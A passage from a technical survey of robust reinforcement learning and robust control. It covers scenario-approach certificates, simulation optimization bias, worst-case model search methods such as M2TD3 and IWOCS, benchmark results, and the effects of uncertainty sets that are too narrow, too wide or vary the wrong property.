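The formula also assumes that the tester knows whether the policy passes on each model, but its expected return must be estimated from a limited number of episodes. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, account for both sources of error. For each sampled model, they run the policy repeatedly and compute a lower confidence bound on its expected return. They then count how many of these bounds meet the required level and allow for the chance that some bounds are wrong.

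The allowance weakens the guarantee. With 200 sampled models, 99.99 per cent confidence in each bound and 99 per cent overall, a perfect score certifies that about 93 per cent of new models meet the requirement, compared with nearly 98 per cent if the returns were known exactly.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on tasks including simulated cheetahs and walkers with varied mass and body size. They compared the certificates with near-exact shares computed from ten million episodes per environment. The certified shares, averaged over ten repetitions, never exceeded the near-exact ones but came close, especially where the policy was reliable. However, the locomotion policies received the robot's mass and size as inputs, which a policy on a real robot may not have. The certificates also assume that the next model comes from the test distribution, and the paper leaves transfer from simulation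 to reality for future work.

### When the sampled models also shape the controller

All these counts hold only if the policy was fixed before anyone drew the test models. If a designer uses the 1,375 models to choose a controller, its success on them is weaker evidence, because the designer chose it for that success. In the extreme case, a policy with memory could identify each of the 1,375 models exactly and succeed on all of them, yet fail on every other model in the range.

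*The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) gave a guarantee that covers design as well as testing. The designer minimizes a linear objective subject to one constraint for each possible model. Each constraint must be convex in the design variables, so that if two controllers satisfy it, every weighted average of them does too. The method replaces the infinitely many constraints with $N$ randomly drawn ones, called scenarios, and solves the resulting problem. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) describe the compromise as robustness against the large majority of situations rather than all of them.

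The guarantee depends on how many scenarios determine the solution. In a plane, two edges are enough to fix the corner of a polygon. Similarly, in a convex problem with $d$ design variables, at most $d$ scenarios fix the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. These *support scenarios* can't serve as a test, but the rest nearly can, apart from a correction because nobody knew in advance which ones would matter. In scenario theory, the chance that the solution violates the constraint on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of models is at most $\beta$ if

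$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

With one design variable, this is the formula for testing a finished policy, and it again gives 1,375 models for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.000001$. Ten variables require about 3,260 models, and 100 require about 15,500. These counts still don't depend on the number of uncertain parameters. Calafiore and Campi had in mind a large family of control problems that are NP-hard if the controller must satisfy the constraint for every model. Sampling turns them into standard convex problems.

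*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) applies the idea to the sideways motion of an aircraft. Seven aerodynamic coefficients are uncertain, and the controller sets the rudder and ailerons from four measured quantities. The design problem is to find a gain matrix $K$ and a Lyapunov matrix $P$ that work on all 2,000 sampled aircraft and minimize the guaranteed bound on cost. The problem isn't convex in $K$ and $P$, because they are multiplied together, but changing variables to $P^{-1}$ and $KP^{-1}$ makes it convex.

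These variables contain 18 free numbers, so the formula above would limit the risk to about 2.5 per cent, with at most a one-in-ten-million chance that the bound fails. After solving the problem, Carè and colleagues found that only four scenarios determined the solution. A bound based on this observed number limits the risk to 1.53 per cent.

They also reuse the 2,000 aircraft to check a stricter requirement. The design guarantees a cost of at most 12.04, and the stricter limit is 20 per cent lower, at 9.63. On 71 of the sampled aircraft, the controller failed a test that would have guaranteed a cost within this limit. They add the four support scenarios to get 75, and conclude from this total that at most 6.94 per cent of aircraft have a cost above 9.63. A designer can therefore optimize a convenient substitute for the real goal, then certify the real goal without new data.

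For this aircraft, imposing the constraint at the corners of the ranges from which the samples came would be better than sampling, if the designer trusted those ranges. The coefficients enter the constraint linearly, so if it holds at the $2^7 = 128$ corners, it holds for every aircraft in the ranges. The bound on cost could rise but not fall, since any solution that meets the constraint at the corners also meets it at every sample. The scenario method is better when the samples come from data and the ranges are unknown, or when there are many parameters, since 30 coefficients would give about a billion corners.

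### Non-convex problems and learned policies

A neural-network policy doesn't satisfy the convexity condition, so the formula doesn't apply. Even if it did, each weight would count as a design variable, and a policy with a million weights would need about 100 million sampled models for a risk of 1 per cent.

*Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a paper on scheduling power plants, notes that the classic proofs use convexity only to limit the number of support scenarios. If that number can be limited another way, the guarantee still holds.

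Finding the support scenarios is harder without convexity. In a convex problem, they are usually the scenarios whose constraints the solution only just satisfies. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that in non-convex problems, scenarios with room to spare can also belong to the support. Suppose controller A works on every sampled pendulum except one, while controller B works comfortably on all of them but has a worse objective value. The optimizer picks B. Without the difficult pendulum it would pick A, so that pendulum is a support scenario even though B handles it easily.

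Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) therefore propose to find the solution first, then count the scenarios that determine it, called support scenarios, and state the guarantee based on that count. Garatti and Campi show in *Non-convex scenario optimization* that the main results of this "wait-and-judge" approach remain valid without convexity. For the policy that memorizes its training models, every scenario is a support scenario, so the guarantee is vacuous, as it should be.

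Reinforcement learning has trouble meeting another condition, which Carè and colleagues state explicitly. The solution must not change when the designer adds a model on which it already succeeds. PPO averages gradients over all its simulators, so an extra simulator changes the policy even if the robot in it never falls. The support of a PPO policy may therefore include nearly all its training models, and checking this would require retraining on many subsets.

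Recent applications mostly keep the sampled problem convex and small. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses scenarios to certify that a stochastic system stays safe, with constraints that are affine in the design variables. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) solves a convex program under sampled constraints. *From Global to Local* (2026) applies the approach to reachability learning, in which a network learns which states let a system reach a target or avoid danger. Once a neural-network policy is trained, testing it on newly sampled models is usually simpler than working out which training models influenced it.

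### Simulation optimization bias

The average return on the training models has the same weakness as a pass on them. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting error the *simulation optimization bias*. Let $\hat J_n(\pi)$ be a policy's average return on $n$ sampled models and $J(\pi)$ its average over the whole distribution. The bias is

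$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_\pi J(\pi) \;\ge\; 0.$$

It can't be negative. The truly best policy's average score on the sample equals its true score in expectation, and the policy that does best on the sample scores at least as high there.

If the three lengths in the table of gentle and stiff pendulum policies are equally likely, the gentle policy has the best true average return, 75. A designer who draws one length and picks the better policy for it gets a training return of 90, 95 or 65, which averages 83.3, so the bias is 8.3 points. One time in three, the designer picks the stiff policy, whose true average is only 69. The chosen policy's true return therefore averages 73, and the designer's disappointment, the gap between this and the average training return, is 10.3 points. With two draws, the bias falls to 3.6 points.

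Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never increases with more models. A policy's average performance over $n+1$ models equals the mean of the $n+1$ averages obtained by leaving out one model at a time. A single policy has to serve all these smaller samples, so it can't beat policies tailored to each. In their example, someone must set a catapult's spring to throw as low as possible without knowing whether the catapult is on Mars or Venus. With 30 random draws of the planet, the bias is still about 0.9 metres of height.

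The same effect creates a gap in a proof about linear-quadratic control. To bound the loss from training on $M$ sampled systems, Fujinami and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from its expectation. The inequality holds for a controller fixed in advance, but they also apply it to the controller trained on those same systems. A complete proof would have to bound the error for all candidate controllers at once. The difference is probably small for a pendulum controller with two gains. In their experiments with 10, 20 and 500 systems, larger samples gave controllers with lower cost on the full distribution.

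Muratore and colleagues use the bias to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm, SPOTA, trains a candidate policy on one set of sampled simulators. It then draws several new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. On each new set, it compares the returns of the two policies under the same starting positions and sensor noise. The difference estimates how much return the candidate gives up. This estimate tends to be too high, and therefore cautious, because the references have trained on the new simulators and the candidate hasn't. If an upper confidence limit on the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, SPOTA starts again with more simulators.

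The method's caution depends on finding the best reference policy for each set, but reinforcement learning may find only a decent one. Some reference policies did worse than the candidate policy. When this happens, the algorithm looks for a better reference among the others, and if there is none, it counts the difference as zero. Most of the computation also goes into policies that nobody will use.

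They tested SPOTA on two real machines, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained only on the nominal model solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. Policies from SPOTA and EPOpt, which both train on randomized models, transferred in most cases. The experiment is good evidence for training on many models, but it doesn't show that the stopping rule made the policies more reliable.

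## Searching a continuous set for its worst model

Random draws and grids can test a finished policy over a continuous range of models. Training against the worst model in that range is harder, because the algorithm has to search for it again whenever the policy changes. M2TD3 learns to estimate how the return depends on the physical parameters, then uses gradient descent on that estimate to look for the parameters with the lowest return. IWOCS runs simulated episodes to find a bad model, trains a policy for that model and adds the model to a growing finite list. Both methods need a simulator that accepts any parameter values in the range.

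### A critic with the length as an input

Tanabe and colleagues built M2TD3 on TD3, a standard algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. They intended it for problems with fixed-model uncertainty, such as a factory whose robot arms all differ slightly and need a common controller.

M2TD3's critic takes the physical parameters as an input, along with the state and the action. For the pendulum it estimates $Q(s, a, \ell)$, the return after applying torque $a$ in state $s$ on an arm of length $\ell$. The policy itself still doesn't receive the length. For each episode the algorithm draws a length, runs the policy on that arm with some exploratory noise, and stores the length with every transition. If the arm was 1.07 metres long, the critic's target is

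$$y = r + \gamma \, Q(s', \pi(s'), 1.07).$$

The critic's estimate and its target use the same arm length, and the target takes no minimum over models. The critic therefore learns the return for an arm whose length stays fixed for the whole episode.

The algorithm looks for the worst length in a separate step. For any candidate length $\hat\ell$, it averages the critic's estimates over a batch of $B$ stored states:

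$$\hat J(\pi, \hat\ell) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} Q(s_i, \pi(s_i), \hat\ell).$$

The critic is a neural network, so the algorithm can differentiate this average with respect to the policy's weights and the length. Each update moves the policy's weights a small step up the gradient and $\hat\ell$ a small step down. The search needs no extra simulation. Tanabe and colleagues chose simultaneous small steps because alternating full updates can diverge.

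Robust MPO takes a separate minimum at every transition, so the model can switch at every step. M2TD3 must use one length for the whole batch. Zouitine and colleagues still classify M2TD3 as a method for switching models, but M2TD3's critic target supports Tanabe and colleagues' description, because the length in that target never changes within an episode.

The average is flawed, though, because its states come from arms of many lengths, while the true return on the longest arm depends on the states that arm visits. If the policy lets long arms tip over, large tilts are common on those arms but rare in the batch.

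M2TD3 reduces this mismatch by changing how it draws lengths for new episodes as training continues. At first it draws them uniformly, so that the critic learns about the whole range. Later it draws them from progressively narrower bell curves centred on the current candidates for the worst length. More of the stored states then come from arms with lengths near those candidates. If the curves narrowed too early, the critic would be inaccurate at other lengths, and the search could miss a worse one.

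### Several candidates for the worst model

A single candidate can mislead the policy even if the critic is exact. Suppose a pendulum policy can be tuned to any length $x$, and its return on an arm of length $\ell$ is $95 - 500(\ell - x)^2$. The most robust choice is $x = 1.0$ metre, which returns 75 at both ends of the range and more in between.

If training starts there with a candidate of 0.9 metres, the candidate moves to 0.8 metres, because the return is lower on shorter arms. Training then tunes the policy to 0.8 metres too. Its return is now 95 on the candidate but 15 on the 1.2-metre arm. Gradient steps can't move the candidate to 1.2 metres, because the slope at 0.8 metres never points towards longer arms.

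With a second candidate at 1.2 metres, the policy stays near $x = 1.0$. When it drifts towards one end, the candidate at the other end becomes the worse of the two, and training against that candidate moves the policy back. Tanabe and colleagues give this as one reason for using several candidates; another is that the critic has local minima. At the best policy, two or more models may be equally bad, and training against only one of them would not keep the policy there.

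M2TD3 normally keeps five candidates. At each update, the policy trains against the candidate with the lowest average estimate, and only that candidate moves. If a candidate comes too close to another or has rarely been the worst, the algorithm replaces it with a random new one.

Tanabe and colleagues tested these choices on one task, an inverted pendulum with an uncertain pole mass. Over ten training runs, the worst-case return averaged 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. It fell to 541 when the algorithm kept candidates that were rarely the worst. Keeping candidates that were too close to each other did not lower the return, which was 907. The average return was higher with several candidates than with one, but the gap between one and five is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

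### M2TD3 on 19 tasks

The main experiments used six simulated robots with one, two or three uncertain properties, and ten training runs per method. The number in a task's name is the number of uncertain properties. The worst-case returns come from the grids described earlier, so a worse model may lie between the tested ones. The adversarial method in the table is Pinto and colleagues' method, modified so that the adversary sets physical parameters instead of forces.

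| Task | M2TD3, worst | Randomization, worst | Adversarial, worst | M2TD3, average | Randomization, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 1,640 | −1,770 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Walker 1 | 2,830 | 2,190 | 90 | 3,700 | 3,590 |
| Inverted pendulum 1 | 822 | 318 | 153 | 966 | 932 |
| Half-cheetah 1, small range | 5,270 | 6,760 | −520 | 6,000 | 8,110 |
| Hopper 1, small range | 2,880 | 3,420 | 510 | 2,960 | 3,440 |

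Domain randomization had the higher average return on 13 of the 19 tasks, and M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on 13, so each method usually did better on the quantity it optimizes. On Ant 2, M2TD3's average return was about 900 points lower, but its worst-case return was about 2,500 points higher. On the inverted pendulum, domain randomization did well over most of the parameter range but badly when the pole was light.

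On four of the six tasks where randomization had the better worst case, the difference was smaller than its standard error. The other two were the small-range tasks, which Tanabe and colleagues had added to study the effect of the uncertainty set's size. On both, randomization's worst return was higher than M2TD3's average. M2TD3 had learned a poorer controller, and its worst case would still have been lower even if it had earned its average return on every model. Tanabe and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis, and add that when the return hardly varies over the range, raising the average also tends to raise the minimum.

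The large gap between M2TD3 and adversarial training overstates the value of the search, because the adversarial method ran on DDPG, an older and weaker algorithm than TD3. When Tanabe and colleagues rebuilt M2TD3 on DDPG, its worst-case return on Ant 2 was 950. So somewhat less than half of the 5,900-point gap comes from the way the adversary trains, and the rest comes from the base algorithm. Still, the DDPG version beat adversarial training on all 19 tasks.

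It also beat M3DDPG on 17 of them. M3DDPG uses the worst parameters in the critic's target at every step, which guards against parameters that change during an episode. The parameters in these tests stayed fixed during each episode, so that protection brought no benefit.

### IWOCS: a list that grows

M2TD3 depends on a critic that is accurate for every length, including lengths that rarely appeared in its training. Zouitine and colleagues avoided this kind of critic because it might generalize poorly. Their method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), trains on one model at a time and evaluates policies by running them.

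The idea comes from an equality that holds for memoryless policies and rectangular sets:

$$\max_\pi \min_M J(\pi, M) = \min_M \max_\pi J(\pi, M).$$

On the right-hand side, each model has its own best policy, and the minimum picks out the model whose best policy performs worst. Finding that model requires only ordinary training, repeated for different models.

IWOCS starts with one model and trains a policy and a critic for it. Call the resulting values $Q^*_0(s,a)$. In every later round $i$, it combines the critics of all models on the list by the rule

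$$Q_i(s,a) = \min_{j \le i} Q^*_j(s,a),$$

and the current policy chooses the action with the highest $Q_i$. The algorithm then searches the whole continuous set for the model on which this policy has the lowest return. If that return matches the value that $Q_i$ predicts for the starting state, to within a tolerance, IWOCS stops. Otherwise it trains on the new model, adds it to the list and repeats.

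One advantage of IWOCS is that it searches for a bad model only once per round, whereas robust dynamic programming has to solve a minimization for every state and action in every sweep. In a small grid world with 25 possible wind strengths, IWOCS found the worst one after two rounds and reached the same value as robust dynamic programming.

### Why the loop can miss the robust optimum

As the list grows, $Q_i$ can only fall, but never below the best achievable worst-case value, so it must converge. This guarantee is weak because it would also hold if IWOCS added models at random. Zouitine and colleagues state that the limit need not be the robust optimum.

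The value rule is too optimistic because each $Q^*_j$ assumes that the controller will then follow the best policy for model $j$. Suppose a robot can stop at the entrance to a corridor and earn 60 points, or enter and try one of two doors. An open door earns 90 points and a locked one earns nothing. Only the right door is locked in model A, and only the left door is locked in model B.

With both models on the list, entering is worth 90 under both A and B, so the rule assigns it 90 and the robot enters. At the doors, each choice has a minimum of zero. The robot has to pick one arbitrarily and earns nothing under one of the two models, whereas stopping at the entrance would have guaranteed 60.

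The stopping test detects the gap between the predicted 90 and the actual zero, but the search then returns a model already on the list, and adding it again changes nothing. A rectangular set would also contain a model with both doors locked. Adding that model to the list would reduce the value of entering to zero, and the robot would stop at the entrance. Zouitine and colleagues note that the sets in their robot benchmarks are not rectangular.

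### IWOCS with neural networks

For the robot tasks, Zouitine and colleagues trained on each model with SAC, an algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. They trained an additional critic without this bonus so they could compare values across models.

The final controller is a collection of policies. In each state, it finds the best action under each listed model, computes that model's estimate for it, and applies the action with the lowest estimate, so it acts as if the hardest listed model were the real one.

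A critic's estimates are unreliable in states absent from its training. For each listed model, IWOCS therefore also trains a network that predicts the next state. If this network badly mispredicted the latest transition, the controller excludes that model's critic. If it excludes every critic, it uses a default policy that IWOCS trained beforehand with domain randomization.

This check also gives the controller some information about which model it is running on, because a network that has learned to predict a heavy robot will mispredict a light one. M2TD3's single network receives only the current state, which complicates comparisons between the two methods. If IWOCS does better, this small amount of memory may be part of the reason, along with the search.

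IWOCS searches with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. CMA-ES samples parameter values from a distribution, runs the policy on each, and then moves and reshapes the distribution around the values with the lowest returns. It needs no derivatives and can escape shallow local minima. A second version of IWOCS searches a grid instead, which is practical only with two or three parameters.

### IWOCS on 11 tasks

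The comparison used the tasks with two and three uncertain properties and took the earlier methods' scores from Tanabe and colleagues. IWOCS had the same number of training steps as M2TD3, four or five million, divided among its policies. This total excludes the episodes IWOCS used for searching.

Returns on different robots have different scales, so Zouitine and colleagues normalized them. If $v$ is a method's worst-case return, its score is

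$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}|},$$

where $v_{\text{TD3}}$ is the worst-case return of plain TD3 after training on the default model only. A score of 0 is no better than plain TD3, and a score of 1 equals M2TD3.

| Task | Randomization | IWOCS, grid search | IWOCS, evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Ant 3 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
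| Half-cheetah 3 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Hopper 2 | 0.87 | 6.52 | 6.34 |
| Hopper 3 | 0.73 | 4.94 | 4.64 |
| Inverted pendulum 2 | 0.15 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Walker 3 | 0.65 | 2.33 | 2.10 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 0.70 | 2.04 | 1.88 |

The two hopper tasks account for much of the average. Over the other nine tasks, the grid version scores 1.22 and the evolutionary version 1.08, which is only a little better than M2TD3. However, the hopper scores are not an artefact of the normalization. The published figures imply that the score of 6.52 on Hopper 2 corresponds to a worst-case return of roughly 3,300, compared with 533 for M2TD3.

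The evolutionary search came close to the grid search on most tasks, which is encouraging for uncertainty sets with too many parameters to search on a grid. The grid search also has an advantage here because the evaluation measures worst cases on a grid too.

Both versions failed on the ant, whose range includes models with almost no mass and almost no friction. The ant moves chaotically in these models, and Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the resulting data were too noisy for SAC to learn a good policy. The problem seems confined to the hardest models, since both versions matched M2TD3's average return on Ant 2. A method that trains separately on each worst model is especially prone to this problem, because some worst models may be nearly impossible to control.

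IWOCS also had the highest average return on the nine tasks without an ant, although it doesn't optimize the average. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that the default policy helps because it takes over on models unlike those on the list.

### Runs that settle on different worst cases

The paper traces the search in each of ten runs on a humanoid stand-up task with two uncertain properties. All ten began with the same worst model, on which the default policy had a return of 56,700.

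Six runs went on to other models. Their final worst-case returns were between 68,800 and 74,600, and there were five different worst models across the six runs. No run added more than three models to its list.

The remaining four runs stopped after one round because the search returned the same model again. Their worst-case return was still exactly 56,700, yet the same table lists returns of 138,000 to 158,100 on that model for the policies that had just trained on it. The most likely explanation is that the combined controller was still using its default policy there, perhaps because the check on the critics was too strict. A predicted value that high should have failed the stopping test, so the runs seem to have ended because the search found no new model to add, as in the corridor example.

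### Limiting the set by how far the robot moves

M2TD3 and IWOCS require the designer to give a range for each parameter. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, 2019) instead limits how much the parameters may change the robot's motion. It measures this change with the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. In a simulator without noise, this is the distance between the two models' next states. A model with a slightly longer arm is therefore close to the nominal model, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is infinite.

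The method allows all parameter vectors $\phi$ for which the squared distance from the nominal simulator, averaged over states and actions, is at most $\epsilon$. Near the nominal parameters $\phi_0$, this set is approximately an ellipsoid,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi - \phi_0)^\top H (\phi - \phi_0) \le \epsilon,$$

where the matrix $H$ measures how sensitive the motion is to each parameter. If $g$ is the gradient of the return with respect to the parameters, the most harmful point of the ellipsoid is, to first order,

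$$\phi = \phi_0 - \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}\; H^{-1} g.$$

Suppose two parameters affect the return equally, but a unit change in the first shifts the next state twice as far as a unit change in the second. The first parameter's entry in $H$ is then four times as large, so the search moves it a quarter as far as the second. This lets a designer who doesn't know sensible ranges for friction and mass set one number, $\epsilon$, for both.

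The algorithm repeats such steps until it has nearly converged on a worst model, updates the policy on that model and starts again. It estimates $g$ by adding random noise to the parameters and recording how the return changes, so it doesn't need derivatives of the simulator. Abdullah and colleagues first considered using a neural network to represent the worst model, but on a cart-pole task that produced motions in which the pole's angle changed while its angular velocity did not. Searching over the simulator's own parameters rules out such physically impossible motions.

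The limit applies only on average, so the worst model may differ greatly from the nominal one in a few states. The search also follows a single candidate and can stop at a local minimum, as M2TD3 can when it uses only one.

Monotonic robust policy optimization, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, stays closer to domain randomization. It uses a lower bound on the worst-case return, based on the average return and the differences between models. Training adjusts the policy and the distribution of sampled models to raise this bound. In theory, the worst-case return never falls from one round to the next, but the practical algorithm only approximates the theory.

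### Gradients through the simulator

If the simulator's equations are differentiable, an algorithm can compute the effect of each parameter on the return directly. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, do this for systems that evolve in continuous time, $\dot x = f_\xi(t, x, u)$, where $\xi$ contains the uncertain parameters. They first simulate the system forwards. Then they integrate a second equation backwards in time, which gives a vector $p_t$ that measures how much a small push at time $t$ would change the total cost. The gradient for the adversary is

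$$\nabla_\xi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T p_t^\top \, \nabla_\xi f_\xi(t, x_t, u_t) \, dt\right].$$

In each round, the adversary takes many gradient steps towards the worst parameters before the policy trains against them. With exact gradients, the policy's worst-case cost approaches the optimum at a geometric rate. The proof assumes that both the policy's and the adversary's gradients become small only near an optimum. This assumption rules out the local minima that cause problems for M2TD3.

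The experiments used a linear system with two state variables and two control inputs, plus an unknown nonlinear term represented by a small neural network. The uncertainty set contained every choice of the network's weights within fixed limits. Against an untrained policy, the search without derivatives raised the cost to only 82 per cent of the level the gradient search reached (0.818 against 1.000, over five runs).

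Veeravalli and colleagues then tested each trained policy against a new adversary. Their best method had a normalized cost of 0.410 when trained with an adversary and 0.510 when trained without one. The standard errors were 0.130 and 0.157, so five runs are too few to establish the benefit. Training with an adversary that searched without derivatives gave a cost of 0.572, no better than training without an adversary. A robust version of REINFORCE, an older algorithm that works in discrete time steps, had a cost of 0.974.

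The result suggests that how well a method searches for the worst model matters as much as whether it searches at all. Accurate gradients are harder to get for walking robots, though. The return can jump when a foot begins to slip, and the derivative can't be used to predict the return on the other side of the jump. Evolutionary search avoids this problem because it only compares returns.

### The October 2026 benchmark

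*RobustRLlib*, the most recent broad comparison, put 17 robust methods and six standard ones into one library and tested them under 273 altered conditions. The main part covers 14 of the robust methods and all six standard ones under 220 conditions, with five training runs each. The tasks include walking, moving objects, navigation and driving. For three of the walking robots, the mildest alterations change gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 per cent, and the strongest by 40 per cent.

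Scores are scaled so that two reference returns for each task equal 0 and 100. At the mildest level, robust methods outscored standard ones by 10.3 points on average. Their lead was smallest, at 5.1 points, at the strongest level, where conditions differed most from those of training and both groups scored lower.

Domain randomization combined with SAC performed best under changed dynamics and delays. A method trained against an adversary that disturbed only observations performed best under both noisy observations and altered actions. The benchmark paper concludes that a method's intended purpose poorly predicts where it will perform best. When several kinds of change occurred together, even the strongest methods fell below half of their normal score.

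A separate test, in which a simulated Franka arm opens a drawer, shows how much the choice of score matters. Domain randomization with PPO succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, about as often as a method designed for safety. But it exceeded the joint strain limit in every episode, while the safe method stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes.

The library includes neither M2TD3 nor IWOCS, and its scores are averages over altered conditions. A method that gives up some average return to raise the minimum, as M2TD3 did on Ant 2, could lose on this benchmark even if its search worked perfectly. The good results for domain randomization are evidence about average performance under changed physics. They don't show whether a current method that searches for the worst model would achieve a higher minimum.

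## When the uncertainty set is wrong

Even a perfect search for the worst model protects a robot only against models in the uncertainty set. The real system may lie outside it because the designer chose the ranges too narrowly, varied the wrong properties, or assumed a fixed model when the real system switches between models. A very wide set probably includes the real system, but the policy may then give up most of its performance to cope with models that never occur.

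### A set that is too narrow

Suppose the pendulum's designer expects arms between 0.8 and 1.1 metres long. A gain of $K = 11$ keeps every arm in this range upright, so the worst-case return looks good. If a user clamps the weight at 1.2 metres, the arm tips over. Training doesn't reveal this problem because no simulated arm fails.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested how a narrow uncertainty set affects Robust MPO on the pendulum swing-up task. Their usual set contained the values 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and they tested on 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. (They describe these values as arm lengths in metres in their discussion, but as ball masses in kilograms in their list of settings.) They kept the first two values in the set and changed the third to 1.2, 1.3 or 2.0. They report that performance on the test models improved as the third value approached the test values.

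These three lists don't show whether the benefit comes from similarity to the test models or from training on a more extreme model. The values 1.2 and 2.0 are both 0.3 from the nearest test value, but the test values fall inside the trained range with 2.0 on the list and beyond it with 1.2 or 1.3. A third value of 3.0, which is extreme but unlike the tests, would help to separate the two explanations.

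Either way, the remedy is to extend the list of simulated models towards the most extreme system the robot may meet. Adversarial training likewise needs a force limit that covers the strongest forces the robot may meet, since robots fell much more often under forces above the training limit. But a designer who doesn't know where the extremes lie may extend the uncertainty set too far.

### A set that is too wide

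Suppose the uncertainty set includes a model on which no policy can do well, such as an arm too heavy for its motor. The returns of two hypothetical policies show what can happen.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 63.7 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The worst-case rule picks B, which scores 80 points lower than the other policy on the first model and 70 lower on the second, but one point higher on the third, where both policies fail. The average is much less sensitive to the third model. If the first two models are equally likely, B has the higher average only when the third has a probability above about 98.7 per cent.

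Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, compared policies trained for one wide set with policies trained for many smaller ones. The latter receive the current set's centre and width as extra inputs, so they can be bolder when the set is small. One task used a half-cheetah with uncertain torso mass, joint friction and failure rates for six joints. In the other, a robot arm had to insert a peg of uncertain size into one of two boxes.

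They tested each policy on 20 new sets, drawing 50 robots from each set and recording the lowest and average returns. They applied this comparison to EPOpt and to Worst Cases Policy Gradients (WCPG), which estimates the spread of future returns and trains on the lower part. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Training | Half-cheetah, lowest | Half-cheetah, average | Peg, lowest | Peg, average |
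|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, one wide set | 2,272 | 2,717 | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| EPOpt, many sets | 3,806 | 4,477 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| WCPG, one wide set | 3,747 | 4,305 | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| WCPG, many sets | 3,871 | 4,433 | 68.3 | 92.0 |

The wide-set EPOpt policy for the half-cheetah must have trained poorly, so its large difference from the many-set policy may not be due to the width of its set. On the full range of robots, which the wide-set policy had trained for, it averaged 1,516 and the many-set policy averaged 3,360. The many-set policy's extra input gave it no advantage in that test, because the set is the same for every robot. With WCPG, the half-cheetah difference is smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

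Peg insertion is better evidence because training for many sets helped both methods by a wide margin. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, while the farther one accepts every size. A cautious policy for the full range of sizes should always go to the farther box, but a policy for a range that includes only small pegs can use the nearer one.

### Minimizing regret

A designer can keep a hopeless model on the list and change the rule for choosing a policy. The *regret* of a policy on a model is its shortfall from the best return that any policy achieves there. *Minimax regret* chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

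$$\min_\pi \; \max_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \; \Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', M) - J(\pi, M)\Big].$$

In the table of A and B, policy A has regrets of 0, 0 and 1, while B has regrets of 80, 70 and 0. A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 80, so the rule picks A. A model on which every policy does equally badly gives them all zero regret, so it can't affect the choice.

Dennis and colleagues applied this criterion to the design of training environments in 2020. Their method trains one network to build environments, such as mazes, and two policy networks to solve them. The builder's reward is the second policy's return minus the first's. An unsolvable maze gives both policies the same low return, so the builder gets no reward for it, whereas an ordinary adversary would be rewarded for building only unsolvable mazes.

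The difference between the two policies' returns equals the first policy's regret only if the second policy is the best possible. If both fail in a hard but solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, as it would be for an unsolvable maze. In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues found that common regret estimates correlated more closely with the policy's success rate than with its actual regret, so much of the training took place in environments the policy had already mastered. They proposed training on environments that the policy solves sometimes but not always.

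Beukman and colleagues raised a separate objection the same year that applies even to exact regret. Suppose a policy can't tell two models apart and must have a regret of at least 50 on one of them. An adversary that maximizes regret will keep proposing those two models. If the regret on a third model is 40 and training could reduce it to zero, the adversary still won't propose that model, so learning stops. Their remedy fixes the policy's behaviour on the models where the largest regret can't fall further, then minimizes the largest regret among the models that the policy can distinguish from those.

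A much older complaint from decision theorists is that regret depends on policies nobody would choose. If we add a policy C to the table with returns of 0, 0 and 90, a policy can now do well on the third model, and the largest regrets become 89 for A, 88 for B and 100 for C. The rule switches from A to B, although the returns of A and B haven't changed and C is the worst of the three by this measure. The designer again gives up 80 and 70 points on the first two models to gain one on the third.

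### A set that varies the wrong property

Widening a range doesn't help if the real system differs from the simulated models in some other way. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) isolates this problem by randomizing one property during training and varying a different one in the tests. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same design and gives the ranges.

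| Robot | Property varied in tests | Property randomized instead |
|---|---|---|
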